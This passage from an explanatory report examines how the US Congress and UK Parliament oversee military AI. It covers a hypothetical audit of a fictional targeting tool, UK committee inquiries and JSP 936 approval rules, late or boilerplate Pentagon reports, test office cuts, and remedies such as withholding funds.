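The last row shows no mistakes in a sample of 400 vehicles, but the error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean some 730 missed military vehicles. That is more than the roughly 500 military vehicles the command thinks were in the area, so the sample is almost no help in estimating how many the tool missed.

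The auditors need the new test for that. It has 300 military vehicles in known positions, and the tool finds 270 of them, or 90%, which suggests a true rate of roughly 86% to 93% on video of this kind. Before blaming the tool, the auditors should check whether the new video has more towns than the original test. If the contract requires 95% on such video, Larkfield has not met the requirement. If the contract sets no figure, the auditors can report the result and recommend that the next contract include one.

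Both civilian vehicles in the first row had become part of strike planning. If either could have led to a strike, that was an unreported near miss, and the third claim is false. The auditors should warn the command the same day rather than wait for the final report, because staff may still be using the plan.

The strike files also show a problem with the first claim. The draft finding could read as follows.

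*The command's order requires a second analyst to check any box that staff want to use in planning a strike. Staff used 50 boxes between 9 November 2026 and 1 February 2027. For three of them, we found no record of a second check. One analyst accepted all three on Sundays, when nobody else was on duty. A strike could therefore have relied on one person's judgment. We recommend that the command change the software so that no box reaches strike planners until a second analyst has signed for it.*

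The command might reply that a second analyst had checked the three boxes by telephone. The auditors should then ask for the call records and speak to that analyst. If the evidence supports the command's account, they should correct the finding but still recommend the software change, because the next inspector will not be able to verify an unrecorded call.

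## What parliaments outside the United States are told

US laws list what the Department must tell Congress about autonomous weapons, while British legislators depend more on asking. Ministers sit in Parliament and answer its questions. Committees investigate subjects of their choice and publish recommendations, which the government answers in writing but need not accept. The Ministry of Defence also has internal rules on AI that cover much more software than Directive 3000.09 does, but the approvals they require stay inside the ministry. Legislatures in some other countries vote on large arms contracts before the government signs them.

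### What the House of Lords asked for

The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper house, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, which published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions about autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) answered all 36 conclusions and recommendations. These are the ones that matter most for reporting:

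| What the committee asked for | What the government answered |
|---|---|
| Official definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Yearly figures for spending on AI in defense | Gave no figures, but was exploring ways to provide "a better picture" |
| Proof that legal reviews work for AI weapons, with thresholds for a new review | Described the reviews but gave no thresholds |
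| Enough time and information for Parliament to examine AI policy | Agreed in general terms, with secret matters handled separately |
| The ethics panel's membership, terms of reference, agendas and minutes, and a yearly transparency report | Promised the membership, terms and minutes, and was considering regular reports |

The committee's proposed definition of a fully autonomous weapon was close to the American one but limited to lethal force. The government feared that any official definition would become the starting point for a treaty banning some of these weapons. It also objected that the proposed definition was based on what a system could do, so it might cover a weapon whose controls prevent it from acting autonomously.

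The refusal to define the term makes it harder for legislators to get a list of the weapons it covers. Congress can require such a list because the Department has defined which weapons belong on it, but a British minister who received the same request could reply that the term has no official meaning.

The ministry argued that AI spending is hard to separate out because it is usually part of the cost of a larger program, and compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone. American auditors had the same difficulty. The ministry has good reason not to promise an exact total, but it could still publish what it spends on projects that are mainly AI.

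International law obliges the United Kingdom to review whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The committee made a more specific request about these reviews, asking what would trigger a new one for a weapon that keeps learning after deployment. The Ministry of Defence replied that a new review would be appropriate if an update led to "material changes" in the weapon. It gave no threshold, so Parliament can't tell whether retraining a model counts as a material change.

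The committee also warned the government not to use secrecy to avoid accountability. The ministry promised to share "suitable information" about classified programs through "appropriate mechanisms", and pointed to the closed briefings it had given the committee. Officials therefore decide what is suitable and when to share it, whereas an American classified annex is part of a report that the law requires.

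The government presented its reply as broad agreement. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* quotes the government's claim that the advice to proceed with caution "mirrors the MoD's approach to AI adoption". The defense minister Earl Minto told peers much the same in April 2024, according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* (2024). But agreeing to be cautious commits a government to little, and this one conceded least on the definitions, spending figures and review thresholds that would have let Parliament check how cautious it was. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee lists no current inquiries, so someone else will have to follow up on the government's promises.

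### What the Commons committee added

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (January 2025) examines whether the UK can build and adopt military AI quickly enough. The committee left questions of safety and accountability to the House of Lords and did not invite evidence on them. In most of its recommendations, it urges the ministry to move faster and accept more risk.

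The inquiry still showed that Parliament could find out little about the ministry's progress. In June 2022 the ministry's AI strategy required every part of defense to respond with its own plans within six months. Two and a half years later, the committee could not tell which parts had done so, and only the Army had published a full AI strategy. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, told the inquiry that the ministry had an unpublished plan for carrying out the strategy. The committee could also only partly compare British military AI with that of similar countries because too little data was public.

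The committee asked the ministry to report its progress against each objective in the strategy and explain how it would measure success. It also asked for a report by July 2025 on whether the ministry had met the aims of its separate data strategy. Such reports would help Parliament judge whether the ministry keeps to its own timetable, but they would not show how often a particular tool makes mistakes or who approved it.

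The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) followed on 4 April, and Parliament's website gives 3 September 2025 as the end of the inquiry. Neither the Lords nor the Commons committee investigated in detail who is accountable for a decision-support system. The Lords committee examined accountability mainly for autonomous weapons, and the Commons committee, which examined every kind of AI, set accountability aside.

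### Who approves AI under JSP 936

The ministry's own rules, set out in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), do cover decision-support systems. They apply to all the armed forces and the ministry's civilian staff. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that staff already had the rules by then. The public version, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is dated November 2024.

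JSP 936 expressly covers software that recognizes objects in surveillance footage, tools that support planning decisions, and language models used in human resources. It leaves out search engines and, where the risk is low, ordinary office software. It sets no minimum number of users, so the fictional Vehicle Finder would be covered even if only one analyst used it, although it falls outside both Directive 3000.09 and the American assessments for systems with at least 500 users.

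Every use of AI must have an ethical risk rating, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The rating determines who must approve the use:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| The highest ratings | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers "by exception" |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defense, such as the committee that approves investments |
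| Moderate or minor | The organization responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

Officials base the rating on the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended, which is a weakness because they may not. Suppose a British command adopted the fictional Vehicle Finder. An error could contribute to a strike on civilians, so the risk without safeguards might be critical. If the command assumed that a second analyst would catch nearly every mistake, it might rate the remaining risk as moderate and approve the tool on its own authority. But analysts can fail to do the second check, as in the invented audit in the previous section. An overseer should ask for the risk ratings with and without safeguards, and for evidence that the safeguards work.

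Staff must repeat the assessment if a change to a project alters its overall risk. If a system poses unacceptable risks, they must halt it safely until they have those risks under control. They must also label documents and images that AI helped to produce, so a strike planner reading a report based on Vehicle Finder's output should know that software was involved.

The rules accept that it may be impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, so they rely on testing to show whether the system works well enough. They therefore require separate data for independent verification, as the Department's testing manual does.

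It is harder to judge how closely projects follow JSP 936. Its cover note describes it as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were unfinished in 2024. Projects that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the added risk. The toolkit for rating ethical risks was not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for AI ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory. Legislators can therefore see who must approve a major risk, but not how officials decide which risks are major.

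The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years. Based on the date of the public version, a review was due by November 2026, so a newer edition may exist. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes additional ministry guidance on how to design AI systems and what evidence to keep about them.

### What leaves the ministry

JSP 936 says that its records of risk decisions will assure ministers, "and thereby" Parliament, that the UK Ministry of Defence uses AI safely. Each organization's board sends a yearly statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check, to the second permanent secretary. Parliament does not automatically receive the risk records, so it has to rely on what ministers tell it and what the ministry chooses to publish.

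In October 2025, the Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork*, a summary of these statements. It lists 17 organizations that have appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, from the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. More than half of the ministry's organizations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a few were not yet using AI. The biggest problem across the statements was a shortage of qualified people. Organizations also wanted more consistent contract terms with suppliers.

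The summary describes these problems fairly openly and calls the ministry's work on responsible AI "formative". But it does not name any military AI system or give the number of systems, approvals at each level, or incidents. It says the amount of governance in each organization matches its AI activity, which readers cannot check without figures for both. It also includes a commitment to act on "recommendations" that it does not list.

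Even the full statements might not show whether a particular tool works. The senior officers make sure their organizations have suitable procedures, but they are not responsible for testing or certifying individual systems. A legislator who wants test results would have to ask for them separately.

The Ministry of Defence has kept its promise to publish the minutes of its ethics panel, whose members come from universities, industry and civil society. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) cover a meeting on 3 December 2025, the panel's first since February. The ministry had not confirmed who would chair the panel in future, and members asked to meet more often. Officials were consulting them on early ideas for updating the ministry's 2022 policy on responsible AI. The update could change what the ministry reports.

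Panel members also warned that decision-support AI used well before a targeting decision can have a large but "invisible" influence on it. They suggested that commands track every instance in which different systems inform a series of smaller actions, which would fill a gap in ordinary decision records. For example, one tool might mark a truck, a second might summarize reports about its owner, and a third might move the truck up a list. The record of each step could look complete even if nobody had checked how an error by the first tool affected the other two.

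These minutes are public, which makes them more open than most American reports on autonomous weapons. They record the advice the ministry received but do not cover any named British system.

### How the British and American designs differ

| Source of information | Who receives it | Is it public? | Timing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British committee inquiry and government reply | Parliament | Yes, except closed briefings | When a committee chooses | Mainly policy |
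| Approval under JSP 936 | Officials, sometimes ministers | No | Before deployment | One use of AI |
| Yearly statement under JSP 936 | The second permanent secretary | A summary, in 2025 | Every year | An organization's procedures |
| British ethics panel minutes | Anyone | Yes | After meetings | Mainly policy |
| American list of autonomous weapons | The defense committees | Not necessarily | Every year until 2029 | Named weapons |
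| American waiver notice | The defense committees | Not necessarily | Within 30 days after a waiver | One weapon |

Suppose American and British analysts both use the hypothetical Vehicle Finder. The British command must rate the tool's risks and get approval, which is more than the American rules clearly require, but neither legislature would automatically hear about it. If engineers then connected the tool to a munition that attacks whatever the tool marks, Congress should learn of the American version from a yearly list or a waiver notice. The British version would need a new risk assessment, and a minister might have to approve the weapon, but JSP 936 would not require anyone to tell Parliament.

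The American design is better for learning about a particular weapon, because it gives committees names and dates and lets them see when a report is overdue. The British inquiries are better for learning why a government made a choice. Anyone can read why British ministers refused to define autonomous weapons, while Congress's four lists do not include the Department's reasons for its definition. A British committee can also investigate decision-support systems without first changing a law, but nobody is required to send it reports, so it has no due dates to check.

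Parliament could get some of the benefits of the American lists without an official definition of autonomous weapons. Each year, it could ask the ministry how many uses of AI it had placed at each risk level, who had approved them, and how many it had halted. The ministry could publish the totals and name the most serious cases in a closed briefing. Much of this information should already exist, because JSP 936 requires each organization to identify the AI it uses, develops or plans. The ministry also included a working description of an "autonomous system" in JSP 936, nine months after refusing to define autonomous weapons, so it could probably count autonomous systems separately.

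Congress could borrow the scope of JSP 936. If the American lists covered every use of AI above a certain risk, they would include a targeting tool like Maven even though a person makes the final decision. Congress would need to define the risk levels itself and ask for each system's rating before safeguards are taken into account. Otherwise the Department could keep a system off the lists by assuming that its operators catch the mistakes.

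## Why reports arrive late, thin or secret

British legislators learn little about particular weapons partly because few reports are due to them. Many reports are due to Congress, but some arrive late or not at all, and others contain little. An overseer can recognize the signs of most of these failures without technical training.

### Missed deadlines

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the test office. Congress later gave the office 60 days from the date the 2026 appropriations act became law to report on how the cuts had affected its testing. The office had still not submitted that report by May 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The report may be late because the office lost most of its staff, but the delay meant the committees were drafting the next defense bill without the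 office's own account of what it could no longer do.

Congress had put the deadline in the statement explaining the act, not in the act itself. Agencies usually follow such statements, but the law does not require them to, so a committee that wants a binding deadline should put it in the act.

A missed deadline is easy to notice if the law gives a date, but harder if the deadline depends on an event that the Department controls, such as the end of the Minab investigation. Committee staff can keep a calendar of due dates that names the official responsible for each report. When a date passes, they should ask to see the draft. If the draft needs only a signature, staff can find out who is holding it. If there is no draft, the Department may never have collected the information.

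### Boilerplate

Suppose a report states that units use the fictional Vehicle Finder "responsibly and with appropriate human oversight". The same sentence could describe a payroll program. A reader can quickly check for boilerplate by substituting another system's name or comparing the text with last year's. If the tool has had three updates and only the dates in the report have changed, probably nobody has looked at the tool again.

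Laws written in general terms encourage vague reports. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, describes a section of the 2026 defense authorization act that requires intelligence agencies to track the "efficacy, safety, fairness" and other qualities of their AI. He warns that this could become box-checking unless these terms are turned into concrete specifications. An agency could report on "efficacy" with general praise, but it would need to give a number if asked how many of a system's flags last month were correct.

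Some reports are thin because nobody has gathered the facts. The Department's Responsible AI Working Council, where its organizations compare how they apply the Department's AI principles, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said the Department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

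A precise figure can also give a committee very little information. On 19 May 2026, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told senators that 1.4 million of the Department's 3 million people had used its generative AI tools. On 12 June, he told an audience at the Hudson Institute that 1.5 million out of 3.5 million were using AI every day. The first figure includes anyone who tried a tool once. If a report to Congress gave either number, readers would need to know what counts as a user.

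### Reports drafted by AI

Michael also told the Hudson audience that AI was helping to write reports for Congress. As an example of how people use the tools, he described an employee who loads the relevant papers into a model and gets a draft in five hours instead of 200 (transcript in Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026). He did not name the report or say how anyone had measured the time.

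If all of the roughly 1,400 reports that Congress required in 2020 took 200 hours each, saving 195 hours per report would free 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 full-time employees. Michael did not claim that every report takes 200 hours, and some surely take far more or less. But drafting still seems to be a small burden for a department of about three million people.

The value of the saving depends on what staff used to do in those 195 hours. Congress loses nothing if they were formatting tables and rewriting old paragraphs, but if they were calling units to ask why two figures didn't match, the Department may have cut the work that finds mistakes.

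When the interviewer raised the risk that models invent facts, Michael replied that "there's risks in everything". He pointed to written policies and to an hour of training with Google, for which 50,000 people had signed up. Neither measures how many errors reach Congress, and the errors may be hard to spot. A model given last year's report on the fictional Vehicle Finder could write a fluent sentence that attributes version 3.0's test results to version 3.2.

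Committee staff can check whether an office gathered its evidence before writing its report by picking five figures and asking for the record behind each. An office that gathered the evidence first should be able to answer the same day. If it needs two weeks, it may have written the figures first.

### Systems that fall outside the rules

As earlier sections described, definitions keep targeting software off the yearly weapon lists, and a user threshold exempts small tools from assessment. How the Department buys a weapon can also limit oversight of it. Programs in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, skip some of the usual steps. Defense News reports that the test office had only 15 of roughly 110 such programs on its oversight list in February 2026.

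The office's formal mandate does not include these programs. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use this and other fast routes to avoid legally required tests. GAO did not report that any service had chosen this route for that reason.

A short list of programs is a warning sign if it comes with no account of what was left out. An overseer can ask how many programs officials considered, how many they excluded and which rule they applied to each. If officials don't know how many programs they considered, they don't know how complete the list is.

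### Secrecy beyond the classified annex

Officials have good reason to move some details, such as the weather in which a targeting tool fails, into a classified annex. They have less reason to classify a figure they also quote in speeches. A committee can ask for an unclassified list of the annex's headings, with the reason for classifying each part. Members who never see the annex would then at least know which questions it covers.

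Non-disclosure agreements, like classification, can keep information from legislators. At the hearing on 19 May, Michael explained why the Department had declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. He listed military uses that he said its contract prohibited, including developing weapons and managing a battle. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said some of those limits had not been public and asked to see the contract. Michael said he wanted the senator to see the terms and promised to work on it, but that non-disclosure agreements stood in the way. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) records the exchange. Senators heard one party's description of a contract they could not read. The Department could avoid this by including a clause in every AI contract that allows the defense committees to see it.

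Rules about who may speak to Congress can have a similar effect. In October 2025, Hegseth ordered almost the whole Department, including the military services, to clear contact with Congress through its central legislative affairs office. The stated aim was consistent messages. One office can also keep track of promises and stop two services from giving Congress different numbers. But an engineer who knows that a tool fails at night now needs clearance before taking a call from committee staff. Federal law still protects service members who contact Congress on their own behalf, though few people will want to rely on that protection to correct a minor error in a report.

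### A new inspector general

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Department of Defense. Congress had changed the law in 2022 to require presidents to give it 30 days' notice of such a dismissal, with detailed, case-specific reasons, as Law & Crime explains. Trump gave Congress neither the notice nor the reasons.

Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025, a federal judge found it "obvious" that the President had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). She held that they had not shown irreparable harm. Even if she had reinstated them, Trump could have given notice and removed them again 30 days later, CBS News reported. The law can make a president explain a dismissal, but this ruling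 gives him little reason to fear the consequences of ignoring it.

Storch's Senate-confirmed successor, Platte Moring, started on 22 December 2025, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General* (2025). By then, the post had been without a confirmed holder for almost 11 months.

The previous gap was much longer. Defense News' *Senate confirms Pentagon watchdog after seven-year vacancy* (2022) reported that the Senate confirmed Storch by 92 votes to 3, nearly seven years after the last confirmed inspector general left. The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, called it the longest such gap in the Department's history and urged senators to end it. During those years, the office continued its audits under acting leaders and announced its first evaluation of AI at the National Security Agency.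 But an acting inspector general, who may want the permanent job or may be gone in a month, might be slower to start an inquiry that the Secretary could block.

Overseers can watch for changes in what Moring's office chooses to examine. The office has continued to publish work on AI, but it is hard to tell from the Advana audit and the follow-up on old recommendations whether it would take on a harder subject, such as a model used in targeting.

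### The test office after the cuts

Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025 told the test office to end work that was redundant or not required by law. He expected it to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended contractor support within seven days and removed all but one of the office's senior executives. GAO examined the results from January to June 2026, and Defense News reported its figures:

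| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered, 45 by September 2025 |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Programs for each civilian post | About 2 | About 4 |

The last row divides the office's workload by its civilian posts, leaving out military staff and contractors. Workload per civilian post nearly doubled even though the office dropped 92 programs from its list. Staff told GAO that they were covering more weapons, often outside their own fields, and lacked expertise in electronic warfare.

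Not every program left the list because of the cuts. Some had finished testing, and the Department had canceled or merged others. The office had decided that the rest no longer needed its oversight. A committee should ask which programs are in that last group.

The reorganization also closed two directorates, one for emerging technologies and one for space, missile defense and networked systems. The office set up new units for cyber and space. Public accounts of the reorganization do not show who now handles AI, so a committee should ask.

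GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it did not find a case in which this had happened. The lack of a known case should reassure a committee only a little, because an office with fewer testers will document fewer shortfalls.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) makes no formal recommendations but suggests that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier and classified programs. It also raises the office's need for more secure workspace, without which the office would struggle to examine classified programs even if it had the staff. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, as an earlier section reported.

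### Who in Congress can read a technical report

Even a prompt and detailed report is of limited use if nobody on the committee can judge it. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists and engineers explained technical subjects to committees. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, when a new majority was cutting the legislature's own costs. Critics had complained that its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it again.

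GAO has taken over some of this work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team that assesses new technologies and helps auditors with technical questions. Audits still take months. GAO's review of the test office took half a year, while the Coons-Reed bill would give committees 30 days to object to an exemption for an autonomous weapon.

Committees also get help from scientists and engineers whom outside programs place in congressional offices as fellows, usually for about a year. A fellow can read a test report the day it arrives and ask which version of the system the testers used. But a fellow who waits four months for a security clearance has only about eight months left to use it, and may leave as the next yearly report is due.

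A permanent technical adviser with a security clearance would be more useful to the defense committees than several fellows without clearances. The adviser would remember last year's figures and could read the classified annex, where most of the failures will be reported. The four committees could also share a few such advisers.

### What officials and their critics disagree about

Officials have a serious argument for lighter oversight. The makers of small drones may revise them every few weeks, so a review designed for a missile that takes ten years to build can be out of date before it ends. Reports take staff away from other work, and an enemy could use a detailed one to learn how to fool a system. Troops can also die if delay forces them to fight without a weapon that would have protected them. In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease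 operational risk."

At the May hearing, Michael said that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". He cited changes in technology, threats from other countries and lessons from the war with Iran, after which the Department wanted weapons that could find and destroy mines by themselves. He also cited the planned Golden Dome missile defense, which would try to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. He argued that different weapons carry different risks and that the policy should change more often than it has.

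The other side argues that speed and scale make oversight more necessary. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican chair, said the Department wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion, a more than 240-fold increase. She said the policy "probably" lagged behind and that oversight should not be mistaken for opposition. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked in writing whether the group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm (Gallego (2026)).

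Outside groups want Congress to write more of the rules. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to use the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act to protect safety, ethics and the Department's legal obligations. Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), who lead three advocacy groups, wrote to the armed services committees asking for a law that keeps people in control of lethal decisions and preserves Congress's role as the systems evolve.

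Michael and Ernst agree on more than their language suggests. Both think the directive is out of date, and both said that the rules should reflect American values. Part of their quarrel comes from treating reviews and reports as the same thing. A waiver notice that arrives 30 days later can't delay a weapon the way a review before fielding can. There is no time to consult a committee when an interceptor has 90 seconds to act, but the Department can send the committee the interceptor's test results months before anyone switches it on.

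It has also become harder to argue that reports cost too much. If AI really can draft a report in five hours, officials can no longer object much to the cost of writing one. They can still object to the cost of collecting evidence, but a well-run program needs most of that evidence anyway.

One remaining disagreement is over who should be able to change the rules. Michael wants a policy that the Department can revise as technology changes, while the advocates want a law that a Secretary cannot rewrite alone. The Department's position is stronger for technical details, which would soon be out of date in a law, than for the duty to inform Congress, because the Department should not decide how much its own overseers learn.

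The other disagreement is over whether fielding a flawed weapon is worse than fielding a good one late. No public evidence settles this for AI, and the answer may differ between a mine-hunting drone and a tool that proposes buildings to bomb.

### Remedies and their record

Congress can withhold money until a report arrives. In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, it held back a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary's office until the Department gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on alleged drug boats, among other material. The Senate's draft for 2027 would hold back three-quarters, which suggests that senators doubt a quarter is enough. A travel limit inconveniences the person who can release the report but takes nothing from troops.

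The threat works only if it becomes law. Cassidy and Swick (2026), in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, point out that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's defense bill in July to protest the war with Iran. The bill contained the travel limit, so the protest also held up one of the Senate's best tools for getting the Minab report. Cassidy and Swick argue that Congress cannot make a disobedient administration follow a reporting law by legal means alone and has to use funding, oversight or even impeachment. Impeachment would be an extreme answer to a late report, but they are right that a reporting duty without a consequence depends on goodwill.

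Extra funding has a mixed record too. In fiscal 2024, the test office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of middle-tier programs. Hegseth cut the office a year later, and it now covers about one in seven of those programs. Congress could better protect such funding by also setting a minimum number of staff or naming the programs the office must cover.

Sunset dates are supposed to end reports that nobody reads. A 1995 law ended many recurring reports around the turn of the century, yet the number required from the Department almost tripled between 2000 and 2020 because committees kept adding new ones. A sunset can also end a useful report by accident. The yearly lists of autonomous weapons will end in 2029 unless Congress renews them. It would be safer to make the committees vote on each report every few years, after asking their staff who had used it.

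Fewer reports would help both sides if Congress chose them well. The committees could drop general accounts of AI strategy and ask for a page and an evidence file on the ten systems whose errors could do the most harm. They could also ask for the figures in a data table, which would leave less room for boilerplate and let staff compare results from year to year. The Senate's draft would move partway toward this by requiring the Department to share details of its safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

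The easiest remedy is to have an official make a promise in public. When Michael told Senator Peters that he would try to show him the AI contract, Peters remarked that he now had "a public commitment". The transcript gives Peters's staff a date and a name to follow up, which is more than most written replies from the Department contain.
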